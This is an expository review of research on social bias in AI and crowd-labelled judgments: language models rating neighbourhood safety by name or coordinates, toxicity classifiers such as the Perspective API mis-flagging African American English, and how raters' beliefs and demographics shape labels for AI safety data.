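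Even with the neutral prompt, the models described some parts of the world less positively than others. Nine of the ten subregions with the least positive descriptions were in the Global South, and the regional pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for the visual type of the scene. Some of this pattern may still reflect real differences in street conditions that a broad visual category would not capture. The models' descriptions were also more positive overall than people's. For 1,000 photographs of Britain and Ireland, people's descriptions had an average sentiment score of 0.39 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the models' averages ranged from 0.82 to 0.98.

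Zhao and colleagues then took pairs of street scenes for which earlier research had recorded the choices of people of different genders, ages and countries. In 81.7 per cent of cases, a model made the same choice for every group, erasing the differences between them. It reproduced the human pattern in only 2.2 per cent. Beneduce and colleagues' results are consistent with this, because personas changed how many scenes a model called unsafe but had much less effect on how it ranked the cities. In terms of the label equation, a persona seems to change a model's threshold more than the weight the model gives to particular features of a street.

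### What a neighbourhood's name adds

None of these tests measured whether the race of a street's residents affects a model's judgment, as it had affected people's judgments in Chicago. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, tested this with text alone. They asked seven language models to rate, from 1 (extremely dangerous) to 10 (extremely safe), how safe it is to walk alone at night in each of 186 neighbourhoods, 77 in Chicago and 109 in Los Angeles. They identified each neighbourhood by name, by latitude and longitude, or by both.

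Six of the seven models gave nearly the same danger rating to all the Chicago locations when they had coordinates instead of names. The standard deviation of their ratings was 0.01 to 0.13 points with coordinates and 0.20 to 1.67 points with names. For GPT-4o, the exception, it was 0.67 points with coordinates and 1.49 with names. Coordinates specify a location as exactly as a name does, but people rarely attach a reputation to them, so a model that looked up the danger of a location should give similar ratings either way.

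The names did carry real information, since every model gave lower ratings to Chicago neighbourhoods with more recorded violent crime (correlations from −0.38 to −0.80). Adding the name also lowered the rating more where a larger share of residents were Black. A model that used crime rates and ignored race would produce both results, because the violent crime rate and the Black share of the population have a correlation of 0.75 across Chicago's neighbourhoods.

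Separating the two requires neighbourhoods with similar crime but different populations, and Nguyen and Lin found only eight such pairs in Chicago. The rating gaps in those pairs were not all in the same direction. Los Angeles offered a better test because the Hispanic share of its neighbourhoods ranges from 4 to 92 per cent and is much less closely tied to crime. The researchers matched neighbourhoods that were at least 50 per cent Hispanic with neighbourhoods that were at most 25 per cent Hispanic, choosing the set of pairs with the smallest total difference in violent crime, which gave 28 pairs. They also ran a regression for each city that controlled for crime and household income.

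The table gives the results in rating points. The regression columns show the change in rating for a one-standard-deviation increase in the group's share of the population, and the last column shows the average gap within the matched pairs. A minus sign means the model rated neighbourhoods with more Black or Hispanic residents as less safe.

| Model | Chicago, Black share | Los Angeles, Hispanic share | Los Angeles, matched pairs |
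|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.06 | −0.06 | −0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.03 | −0.29 | −0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.00 | −0.19 | −0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.27 | −0.62 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.14 | −0.44 | −1.19 |
| GPT-4o | −0.33 | −0.49 | −1.87 |
| DeepSeek V4 | +0.13 | −0.52 | −2.30 |

All the Los Angeles results are statistically significant. When the models were given coordinates instead of names, the gap within pairs was indistinguishable from zero for every model except GPT-4o, for which it was −0.34. Nguyen and Lin give the example of two Los Angeles neighbourhoods with the same crime rate and income, one 11 per cent Hispanic and the other 78 per cent. GPT-4o-mini would rate the second 1.14 points less safe.

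In Chicago, only GPT-4o showed a significant penalty for Black neighbourhoods. Nguyen and Lin attribute this to the overlap between race and crime, and say that data from the city cannot show whether the models penalise these neighbourhoods. But a correlation of 0.75 still leaves about 44 per cent of the variation in the Black share unrelated to crime. For six of the seven models, the 95 per cent confidence interval in Chicago excludes the effect estimated for the same model in Los Angeles. This is modest evidence that most of the models penalise Black neighbourhoods in Chicago less than Hispanic neighbourhoods in Los Angeles, or not at all.

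### Objections to the Los Angeles result

Recorded crime depends partly on where the police go, but the models' caution does not appear to merely follow police activity in Los Angeles. All seven models gave lower ratings to places with more homicides, even after the researchers held constant the offences that officers find for themselves, such as drug possession and trespassing. Almost every homicide comes to light however many officers are on patrol, and in Los Angeles homicides are almost unrelated to officer-initiated offences (a correlation of 0.18). If the models' caution merely followed police activity, ratings should fall as officer-initiated offences rise among places with the same homicide rate, but they were slightly *higher* where there were more of these offences.

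The test is weaker than it could be because the Los Angeles data omit drug offences, and the officer-initiated offences they include are mainly trespassing. The Chicago data are fuller, but the two kinds of offence have a correlation of 0.89. The results make it unlikely that the models are mainly tracking police patrols, but they don't show how large the gap between Hispanic and other neighbourhoods would have been if the researchers had matched the pairs on homicide.

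The matched pairs also differ in income, which probably explains part of the largest gap, DeepSeek V4's 2.30 points. In the regression that controls for income, the difference between a neighbourhood that is 11 per cent Hispanic and one that is 78 per cent Hispanic was only 1.35 points.

A harder problem is that crimes per resident are an imperfect measure of the danger to someone walking at night. A district full of bars and tourists can have a high rate because the victims include visitors, who aren't counted as residents. If such districts in Los Angeles tend to have fewer Hispanic residents, the matching would pair them with residential areas that are more dangerous for a pedestrian than the crime rates suggest. Nguyen and Lin removed parks and other places with almost no residents, which deals with the most extreme cases. As in the Chicago survey, error in measuring actual conditions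 could make the population's composition look more influential than it is.

Two further experiments, both on GPT-4o-mini alone, tested the effect of the name. Nguyen and Lin placed each neighbourhood in the wrong city, asking for example about "the Englewood neighborhood of Los Angeles", although Englewood is in Chicago. The new ratings correlated at 0.89 with the originals. The ratings evidently follow the name, but this doesn't show that the reputation attached to it is false, since the model may have recognised the Chicago neighbourhood despite the prompt.

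The researchers also told the model each neighbourhood's crime rank within its city. In Chicago, the correlation between the name's effect and the share of Black residents weakened from −0.50 to −0.33. In Los Angeles, the correlation with the share of Hispanic residents strengthened from −0.59 to −0.68, and the ratings still showed a significant penalty after the researchers controlled for crime rank. If the name mattered only because the model was unsure about crime, the crime rank should have removed most of the name's effect. However, walking safely at night depends on more than crime, and the model could have taken the name as evidence about lighting or traffic.

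The penalty tended to be larger in models with more knowledge of the city. In Los Angeles, models that were better at placing neighbourhoods in the right part of the city also showed a stronger link between the name's effect and the Hispanic share (a correlation of −0.94). In Chicago the correlation was −0.47 and not significant. With only seven models, this evidence is suggestive at most, but it gives no reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

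Nguyen and Lin could test only models that let them see the probability of each possible answer. The newest was DeepSeek V4, from 2026, and the others were from 2024. The studies of street images included somewhat newer models from the American companies, up to GPT-5.2, but none of this work covers the strongest models of late 2026.

### Seeing the street or recognising the place

A model can sometimes tell where a photograph was taken even if nobody names the place. Huang, Huang and colleagues tested four models on 1,200 images in *AI Sees Your Location*, and the best named the city with 53.8 per cent accuracy. A place's reputation may therefore still affect a model's rating when the location is hidden, as Place Pulse hid it from volunteers.

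Changing a place's name while keeping the image is the cleanest way to measure how the name affects a rating. *UrbanFeel* (2025) told models that the same 100 street images came from Cape Town, Kuala Lumpur, Mexico City, Milan, Paris or Washington, D.C. Most models' judgments changed, but not always in the direction of the city's reputation. GPT-4o rated the streets as much less wealthy when the prompt placed them in Paris or Milan, sometimes below the rating for Cape Town. *UrbanFeel* suggests that an ordinary street falls short of what the model expects of Paris. If so, the weighted average of evidence and expectation does not describe this case, because it predicts that a high expectation raises a rating.

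Other results do follow a city's reputation. Tan (2026), in *Seeing the City or Recognizing the Place?*, cites Kim and colleagues, who found that African cities scored lower on wealth and beauty when the prompt included their location, while Asian and North American cities scored higher. Tan's own experiments tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Qwen3.5 Flash on attributes with a known answer, such as a building's type or an area's population, which makes it possible to tell helpful expectations from misleading ones.

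When Tan replaced the photograph of a building with one of a different type, the models' accuracy on the building's type fell by 59 to 67 percentage points, so they had clearly been using the photograph. For population, Tan swapped in images from another city but left the original city's name in the prompt. Two of the three models did about as well as before, which suggests that they had relied on the name. Tan concludes that whether a model relies on the image or on prior knowledge of the place depends on the task. Disorder has visible signs, as a building's type does, but much of what people mean by safety is as hard to see in a photograph as population is.

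In another experiment, Tan added a false official record to the prompt, such as the wrong number of floors. Predictions usually moved towards the record. As the weighted average predicts, this happened most often for Gemini and Qwen with tall buildings, whose roofs were often outside the picture. GPT-4o-mini followed the record whatever the building's height.

These effects also have to be distinguished from ordinary noise, which is considerable. In *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice* (Tan, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash scored repeated photographs of the same streets in five American cities, with no substantial redevelopment between photographs. A new photograph typically changed a street's scores by two-thirds of the average difference between two streets in the same city. On one street in Oakland, the scores changed by an average of 1.08 points out of 10 between June 2021 and January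 2023, although nothing was built or removed. The trees had lost their leaves and the second day was overcast. About half of the typical change came from the photographs. The rest came from the scoring itself and largely averaged out when Tan asked the questions in different orders.

Tan concludes that such scores can support comparisons between groups of streets but can't identify individual streets that have improved or declined. Group comparisons can still be distorted, because streets photographed in the same round share some of their error. All the models tested also rated streets as worse-looking when the images were degraded. If a poor district had worse photographs than a rich one, its scores would be lower even if social expectations about its residents had no effect on the model.

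Models now produce labels as well as ratings, so their expectations can enter the data used to train later models. The public dataset OpenFACADES contains floor counts that a commercial model generated after receiving a photograph of each building and its floor count from OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-made map. Tan compared these labels with predictions made from images alone. For buildings of 16 floors or more, 97 per cent of the labels fell in the correct range, compared with 47 per cent of the predictions. The model had most likely copied the map for buildings whose tops weren't visible in the photograph. This makes the floor counts more accurate, provided the map is right. But if developers used a model to label streets for disorder and gave it the neighbourhood's name with each photograph, the neighbourhood's reputation could affect the labels.

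## How do raters' beliefs shape what a model calls toxic?

A toxicity classifier scores comments by how rude or abusive they seem, and websites use the scores to hide comments or pass them to a moderator. The social cue in a comment is often the author's dialect. Many Black Americans speak African American English (AAE), which has its own grammar and sounds. Some of its everyday phrases contain words that other people take as swearing. "I saw his ass yesterday", for example, can simply mean "I saw him yesterday". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that a widely used classifier, the Perspective API, scored the first sentence at 95 per cent for toxicity and the second at 6 per cent.

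### From crowd labels to a score

To build such a classifier, developers collect comments and ask several people to label each one under written instructions. They combine the labels by majority vote or by taking the fraction of raters who called the comment toxic. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) used fractions, so a comment that three of five raters called toxic had a target score of 0.6. The developers then train a neural network to reproduce these targets. Whoever uses the classifier chooses a cutoff, such as 0.7, above which a comment counts as toxic.

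The raters whose labels trained Perspective saw only a comment's text, not its author or the surrounding conversation. They also had to judge toxicity, a contested concept. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective, defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The second part of this definition requires raters to predict how strangers will behave. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that toxic conversations on Twitter attract more replies than others, so the prediction may often be wrong. They also point out that Jigsaw's instructions let raters apply the label for rudeness alone, although the published definition requires both parts.

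### Dialect in two sets of tweets

Sap and colleagues examined two sets of tweets that researchers often use to train classifiers. Paid online workers had labelled each tweet in the first set as hate speech, offensive or neither, and each tweet in the second as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Twitter accounts don't usually state the author's race, so Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. They used a model trained on 60 million tweets and census data to recognise words typical of AAE and of "white-aligned" English.

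They then trained a classifier on each set and counted its false positives, which are tweets it labeled offensive or abusive although the raters had not. Finally, they ran both classifiers on a separate collection of 56 million tweets. The last two rows of the table give the average probability each classifier assigned to the label in that collection.

| | First set, "offensive" | Second set, "abusive" |
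|---|---|---|
| Number of tweets | 24,783 | 99,996 |
| Correlation between AAE and the label | 0.420 | 0.355 |
| False positives, AAE | 46.3% | 26.0% |
| False positives, white-aligned English | 9.0% | 4.5% |
| Average probability on new tweets, AAE | 38.7% | 24.6% |
| Average probability on new tweets, white-aligned English | 18.5% | 11.4% |

The correlations alone don't show that the raters made mistakes. The first set came from a Twitter search for terms in a hate speech database. Such a search also picks up AAE tweets that use a reclaimed slur in a friendly way, so the AAE tweets in the set may have contained more strong language than AAE tweets in general. The dialect was also linked mainly to the milder labels, and its correlation with "hate speech" in the first set was slightly negative (−0.057).

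The false positives are harder to dismiss, because the raters had judged those tweets inoffensive. The classifier labelled them "offensive" because it had learned to associate words typical of AAE with that label. The problem doesn't show in its overall accuracy, since it agreed with the raters on 94.3 per cent of AAE tweets and only 87.5 per cent of white-aligned tweets. This is presumably because the raters had labelled most of the AAE tweets "offensive", so a classifier that leans towards that label will usually agree with them.

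Another test used 5.4 million tweets by people who had reported their race in a survey. The first classifier gave Black authors' tweets an average probability of 20.0 per cent of being offensive, against 13.5 per cent for white authors' tweets. This gap is smaller than the one between dialects, as one would expect if many Black authors tweet in AAE only some of the time. Both comparisons assume that tweets in different dialects are equally toxic on average, an assumption the researchers acknowledge they did not test.

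Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and found evidence of racial bias in all of them. Goyal and colleagues recount that a classifier trained on the tweets that experts had labelled flagged tweets in Black-aligned English as sexist nearly twice as often as tweets in white-aligned English.

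### Telling raters who probably wrote the tweet

Sap and colleagues tested whether the labels would change if raters knew more about the author, using 1,351 tweets from the two sets. They divided online workers into three groups and collected five ratings of each tweet from each group. The first group saw only the tweet. The second also saw its estimated dialect and was told to treat dialect as a sign of the author's race. The third was told to consider the author's likely race, which the researchers had inferred from the dialect. All the workers answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The table shows how often they answered "yes" for AAE tweets.

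| Information about the author | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

With "no" scored as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1, the average answer to whether a text could offend anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 with either kind of information. The average answer to whether it offended the raters themselves fell significantly, from 0.33 to 0.25, only when they considered the author's race.

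Chicago residents had reported more disorder where more of their neighbours were Black, but here drawing attention to a Black author made workers' judgments milder. The workers may have recognised a phrase as ordinary AAE once they thought about who was using it. Or, as the researchers suggest, the workers, about three-quarters of whom were white, may not have wanted to seem prejudiced. The reported comparison covers only AAE tweets, so it is also possible that a reminder to think about the author softens judgments of any tweet.

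### What raters believe

The experiment changed what raters knew, but it did not measure what they already believed. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, measured raters' beliefs in two online studies in the United States. In the first, 641 people rated the same 15 posts, five of each of three kinds:

- Anti-Black posts expressed prejudice, often without slurs. One writer preferred not to have Black doctors.
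- AAE posts contained no swearing and nothing hostile to minorities.
- Vulgar posts contained swear words but did not insult any group, such as a complaint about mosquito bites.

Three trained assistants had all agreed on whether each post was vulgar and whether it was offensive to minorities. The participants rated how offensive and how racist each post was, then completed seven questionnaires. One was the Modern Racism Scale, an established test of racist beliefs that asks people how far they agree, for example, that discrimination against racial minorities is no longer a problem in the United States. The other six covered support for free speech even when it offends, belief that hate speech does harm, respect for tradition, insistence on "proper" English, empathy, and altruism.

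The table gives the correlations between these scores and the ratings. A positive number means people with higher questionnaire scores gave higher ratings, and a dash means the correlation was not statistically significant. No questionnaire score correlated significantly with how *offensive* people found the AAE posts or how *racist* they found the vulgar ones.

| Rater's beliefs | Anti-Black posts, offensive | Anti-Black posts, racist | AAE posts, racist | Vulgar posts, offensive |
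|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 | +0.09 | – |
| Free offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 | – | – |
| Harm of hate speech | +0.45 | +0.53 | – | – |
| Altruism | +0.38 | +0.44 | – | – |
| Empathy | +0.29 | +0.29 | – | – |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | −0.24 | – | +0.25 |
| "Proper" English | −0.15 | −0.17 | – | +0.11 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 | +0.08 (borderline) | +0.17 |

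People who scored higher for racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist and the posts in African American English (AAE) as more racist. Racist beliefs account for about 33 per cent of the variation between people in their ratings of anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.57), but less than 1 per cent for AAE posts.

The second study was closer to how developers collect labels. In it, 173 people rated 571 posts, some of which were both vulgar and anti-Black or both vulgar and in AAE. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants rated each post. Racist beliefs again predicted lower ratings of anti-Black posts, with regression coefficients of −0.131 for offensiveness and −0.185 for racism. They also predicted higher offensiveness ratings for AAE posts (+0.133), but this result was only borderline significant, and they did not significantly predict how racist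 those posts seemed. Political views were a better predictor of ratings for AAE posts, which conservatives rated as both more offensive (+0.143) and more racist (+0.206).

The finding about anti-Black posts is therefore solid, but the one about AAE is weaker. Racist beliefs predicted one kind of rating in the first study and, at best, only the other kind in the second.

### Why strictness can't explain the crossing

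In the label equation, a rater's threshold shifts all of that rater's scores by the same amount. Suppose a typical rater gives an anti-Black post 4 out of 5 and an AAE post 2. A stricter rater might give them 4.5 and 2.5, and a more lenient one 3.5 and 1.5. A different threshold could not produce scores of 3 and 2.3, because the first is lower than the typical rater's and the second is higher. If racist beliefs merely made people more lenient, they would predict lower ratings for both kinds of post. Because the AAE posts already had low ratings, the bottom of the scale could hide the effect for them, but it could not turn a negative correlation into a positive one.

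Supporters of free offensive speech rated anti-Black posts as less racist in the first study, but they rated AAE posts as *more* racist in the second (+0.217). Their ratings therefore don't seem to reflect general tolerance.

The same crossing could also appear if people who avoid the ends of the scale or click carelessly tend to score higher for racist beliefs. They would rate the worst posts lower than other people do and the mildest posts higher. The vulgar posts count against this explanation, because they were mild too and racist beliefs did not predict higher ratings for them. The researchers also used attention checks. However, the effect for AAE is so small that not finding one for vulgar posts is weak evidence.

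The crossing rules out a simple difference in thresholds, but it doesn't show which other part of the equation is responsible. A rater who thinks that discrimination has ended may see little harm in a post that mocks complaints about it. That judgment could come from a mistaken belief about facts, a difference in values or both, and the Modern Racism Scale doesn't separate them. Scores for racist beliefs also correlated at 0.70 with conservative politics and at −0.71 with the belief that hate speech does harm, so the studies can't isolate the effect of any one of the three.

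Raters' own race mattered less than the researchers had expected. White and Black participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found AAE posts. Liberals also reacted to the dialect. In an exploratory analysis of the first study, white participants and liberals rated the AAE posts as slightly more racist than the vulgar posts, while Black participants and conservatives did not. Sap and colleagues suggest some raters recognise AAE as Black speech and treat any reference to race as racist.

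### The Perspective API

*Annotators with Attitudes* also tested whose judgments Perspective's scores resembled. The researchers scored the 571 posts with Perspective in October 2021, split the raters into two groups for each belief or identity, and correlated each group's ratings with the scores. For anti-Black posts, the correlation with ratings of racism was 0.29 among raters with above-average racist beliefs and 0.17 among the rest. For AAE posts, the scores correlated more strongly with the ratings of people who insisted on "proper" English than with other raters' (a difference of 0.14). They also correlated slightly more strongly with white raters' judgments than with Black raters' (a difference of 0.08, borderline significant).

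The test doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that Perspective seems to underestimate the toxicity of anti-Black posts much as raters with racist beliefs do. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, so it would be the same if Perspective had added 20 points to every post's score. The difference between 0.29 and 0.17 was only borderline significant (p = 0.056), and it was one of 80 comparisons. The researchers call this part of their work a pilot study.

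Nobody outside Jigsaw can trace such patterns to the people who labelled the data. Hartmann and colleagues list several possible causes of the excess flagging of AAE, including the raters' identities, their instructions and the texts they saw. Jigsaw did not document the raters' demographics. It also retrained the model without numbering the versions, so the scores in older studies may not match those of the current service. When researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way.

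These errors can spread beyond comment sections. Developers of language models used Perspective both to remove toxic text from training data and to test how toxic the finished models were. The filter would remove a disproportionate amount of AAE, and a test that uses the same tool is unlikely to reveal what was wrongly removed. Reward models raise similar questions.

Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will remain active only until 31 December and that Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. Jigsaw's stated reasons are that AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool has fallen. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can still study them. Perspective will also continue to influence other classifiers for some time, such as Detoxify,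 the most widely used open alternative, which was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions.

### What members of a targeted group notice

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, a paper by researchers at Google and Jigsaw, examines whether people judge comments about their own group differently than outsiders do. A contractor recruited three pools of raters in the United States: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five raters from each pool judged each of 25,500 comments from news websites. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest mentioned neither group.

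The pools differed very little on toxicity overall. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 4.3% lower than the LGBTQ pool's and did not differ significantly from the African American pool's. The differences were larger for threats. The control pool's odds of calling a comment a threat were 28.6% lower than the African American pool's and 18% lower than the LGBTQ pool's.

A small overall difference between pools can hide larger disagreements about individual comments, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. On a four-point scale, the average ratings of the African American and control pools differed by at least one point for 12.4 per cent of comments, and the figure for the LGBTQ pool was almost the same. Some differences this large would occur by chance. If individual ratings of a comment had a standard deviation of one point, two random groups of five people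 from the same population would differ by at least a point on more than a tenth of comments. Goyal and colleagues did not report how often random groups differed this much, so it is unclear how much of the 12.4 per cent reflects identity.

The individual comments are more informative, though the researchers picked them from the largest disagreements. One sarcastic comment suggested that a man had avoided being called a terrorist because he wasn't "brown enough". All five control raters called it toxic, but none of the African American raters did, probably because the latter read it as criticism of racism. Another comment said that a news story had left out that the killer was Black and the victims were white. All five African American raters called this one toxic, and none of the control raters did. Perspective gave the first comment a score of 0.56 and the second 0.38.

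*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, LGBTQ+ people and women. Its 2,520 posts came from a collection of machine-generated text about minorities, and 828 people in the United States rated them from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely toxic). Three raters of each post belonged to the group it was about (the in-group) and three did not (the out-group). GPT-4o also wrote comments to go before and after the posts, producing another 4,302 items with some conversational context.

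In-group and out-group labels differed on 27.5 per cent of posts. The researchers call it "missed harm" when the out-group overlooks something the in-group considers toxic, and "amplified harm" when the out-group objects to something the in-group considers harmless. Amplified harm was more common overall and for posts about Black people, and especially for posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. Missed harm was more common for posts about Asian people. Outsiders can therefore be more or less sensitive than the people a post concerns, depending on the group, so a correction that raised or lowered all their ratings would help some groups and harm others.

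*ModelCitizens* asked raters whether a post would be toxic to the target group, which may have encouraged outsiders to be cautious. A non-Muslim judging a post about Muslims, for example, had to guess how Muslims would react. In-group raters did not always agree with each other either. Agreement among all the raters of posts about a given group ranged from 0.30 to 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

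### Models trained on different raters' labels

Goyal and colleagues trained one model on each pool's labels and tested the three models on existing datasets. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

| Model | Artificial sentences | HateCheck | News comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on control labels | 0.973 | 0.746 | 0.903 |
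| Trained on LGBTQ labels | 0.987 | 0.792 | 0.869 |
| Trained on African American labels | 0.972 | 0.709 | 0.914 |
| Perspective | 0.994 | 0.664 | 0.974 |

The model trained on LGBTQ raters' labels performed best of the three on HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech classifiers, and worst on news comments. These scores aren't enough to tell which model best represents a group's views, because the test labels didn't come specifically from LGBTQ or African American raters. The effect of the training labels is clearer in individual examples. One commenter supported LGBT people and objected to calling gay marriage a sin. The model trained on control labels gave the comment a toxicity score of 0.520, while the one trained on LGBTQ labels gave it 0.115.

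One group's labels also did not always help another group. The model trained on African American raters' labels was less likely than the control model to misclassify harmless sentences containing "Muslim" as toxic, but more likely to do so with sentences containing "gay" or "queer".

Suvarna and colleagues used in-group labels as the correct answers when they tested the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The model matched 64.3 per cent of them before any training on the new data, 72.3 per cent after training on out-group labels, 74.9 per cent after training on a majority vote of both groups, and 75.2 per cent after training on in-group labels. The choice of test labels favoured in-group training, but out-group training still produced almost three-quarters as much improvement. The gap between majority-vote and in-group training was about two of the 669 test posts.

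Existing tools did worse. Perspective classified 58.6 per cent of the posts correctly, and OpenAI's moderation tool 63.6 per cent. About 60 per cent of the posts in the dataset were non-toxic, so a program that labelled every post non-toxic would be about as accurate as Perspective.

### Missing context or prejudice?

Raters who aren't told who wrote an AAE tweet may flag it because they don't know what a phrase means to its author, rather than because they are hostile to Black people. The experiment with dialect and race supports this explanation, since raters called a smaller share of tweets offensive when they were told a little about the author. If hostility to Black people were the main cause, a reminder that the author was probably Black should have raised that share, unless the raters were hiding their views.

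The link with raters' beliefs is harder to explain by missing context. No participants in *Annotators with Attitudes* had any context for the posts, but conservatives in the second study and people with stronger racist beliefs in the first still rated AAE posts as more racist than other participants did. They might have been less familiar with AAE, but the studies did not measure this. If familiarity explained the difference, Black participants should have found the AAE posts less offensive than white participants did, but there was no significant difference between the two groups. This comparison is an imperfect test, because many Black Americans don't use AAE and the posts in the first study contained no swear words that raters unfamiliar with AAE could misread.

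Context doesn't always reduce disagreement between raters. In *ModelCitizens*, adding comments before and after a post reduced disagreement between in-group and out-group raters for posts about Black and Asian people, but increased it for the other six groups. The comments also changed labels from harmless to toxic more often than the reverse for posts about Muslims, women and Black people, while labels for the other groups more often changed from toxic to harmless. The posts were about minorities but not necessarily written in African American English, so these findings are more relevant to the value of context in general than to dialect.

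Both explanations can also be true of the same rater. An AAE tweet is ambiguous to someone who doesn't know the dialect, so a belief about Black speakers can influence their rating more than it would a fluent reader's. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving raters a translation of the unfamiliar phrases without mentioning the author's race or dialect. None of these studies included that condition.

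## How much of the disagreement about AI harm comes from who the raters are?

Developers also pay people to judge AI-generated text and images, and use the ratings to test the systems or to train filters for harmful requests. These raters often disagree. If they disagreed mostly along lines of race, gender or age, a developer could predict the disagreement from a short questionnaire and adjust for it by recruiting a different mix of people.

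### Rating a chatbot's replies

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) started with conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for equal numbers across racial and age groups, and asked all of them to judge the chatbot's last reply in the same 350 conversations. After removing 19 raters for careless work, they had 104 ratings of each conversation, whereas most datasets have three to five.

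The raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. A single "yes" made a rater's overall verdict "unsafe", which happened in 33 per cent of cases. This rule can magnify small differences in strictness. If answers were independent, a rater who said "yes" to each question 2 per cent of the time would call 28 per cent of conversations unsafe, and one who did so 4 per cent of the time would call 48 per cent unsafe. Real answers are not independent, so the actual effect is probably smaller.

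The company's own safety experts disagreed with the majority of raters on 34 per cent of the conversations. The experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" in 30 per cent, and the reverse happened in only 4 per cent. Careless mistakes would be more evenly split, so the experts probably applied a stricter standard or noticed things that the other raters missed.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analysed these ratings together with others from the United States and India. In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user returned. Of the 23 Black raters, 70 per cent called this unsafe, compared with 36 per cent of the 25 white raters. Even in this conversation, which the researchers picked as an illustration, whether a rater was Black or white explains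 only about 11 per cent of the variation among those 48 people.

Across the whole dataset, Homan and colleagues found that race often mattered in combination with another factor, such as gender or how harmful the conversation was. South Asian and East Asian women stood out, for example. Indigenous raters were especially sensitive to more harmful conversations, but there were only ten of them.

### Measuring raters' traits as well as their demographics

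In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) collected much more information about each rater. They had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests to an AI assistant, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. They selected 150 of the resulting requests, most of them borderline, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often links to self-harm.

One hundred people in the United States rated every request from 0 to 100. The researchers gave a question about the weather in Seattle as an example of 0 and a request for help with trafficking children as an example of 100. Raters judged each request and its likely consequences by imagining that the assistant would give a helpful and accurate answer. They also reported ten demographic and background characteristics and completed questionnaires on their values, moral concerns, empathy, imagination and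 knowledge of AI. The researchers condensed the questionnaires into three broad factors.

People who had more experience of online toxicity or used social media more often gave higher harm ratings. Male, liberal and more educated raters gave lower ones. Race, religion, income and sexual orientation did not predict ratings on their own. Some traits predicted ratings in combination. For example, political differences in ratings were larger among people with more experience of online toxicity.

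The table shows how much of the variation in ratings each set of predictors explained.

| Predictors | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Raters' traits | 2.3% |
| Raters' traits and their combinations | 6.9% |
| Features of the request, such as the type of harm | 27.3% |
| Features of the request and raters' traits | 30.7% |

Li and colleagues reasonably argue that the figures for traits are low partly because the study used requests ranging from harmless to extreme, so most of the variation was between requests. If half the variation was between requests, traits would explain about 5 per cent of the disagreement over any one request, or 14 per cent if combinations of traits are included.

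The figure for combinations is probably too high, because it comes from a model with 24 predictors and only 100 people. Even 24 random predictors would explain about a quarter of the differences between 100 people's average ratings. The model also did not account for each rater's general tendency to rate high or low. It treated one person's 150 ratings as if they were independent evidence about that person's traits, which makes the effects of traits look more certain than they are.

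It is also unclear why experience of online toxicity predicts higher ratings. People who have faced abuse may have a lower threshold, or they may know more about what such requests lead to. Whether experience predicts higher or lower ratings may also depend on which kind of experience raters are asked about. Homan and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kumar and colleagues, in which people who often saw *others* targeted by toxic content were less likely to rate posts as toxic.

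### What raters notice in generated images

Images give raters more to interpret. For *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Each rated about 50 images from a set of 1,000 that people had asked AI to generate to expose safety problems. They scored from 0 to 4 how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought other people would find it. They also chose a reason from a list and could add a comment.

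Raters often reported bias and sexual content even though the requests behind the images barely mentioned either. The list of reasons included both, so raters had some prompting. In their 5,372 comments, raters also described distorted faces as disturbing, objected when an image did not match the request, and judged the request itself although the instructions told them to judge the image. Some filled in missing context, for example by taking a distorted face as a sign of pain or an unidentified flag as American.

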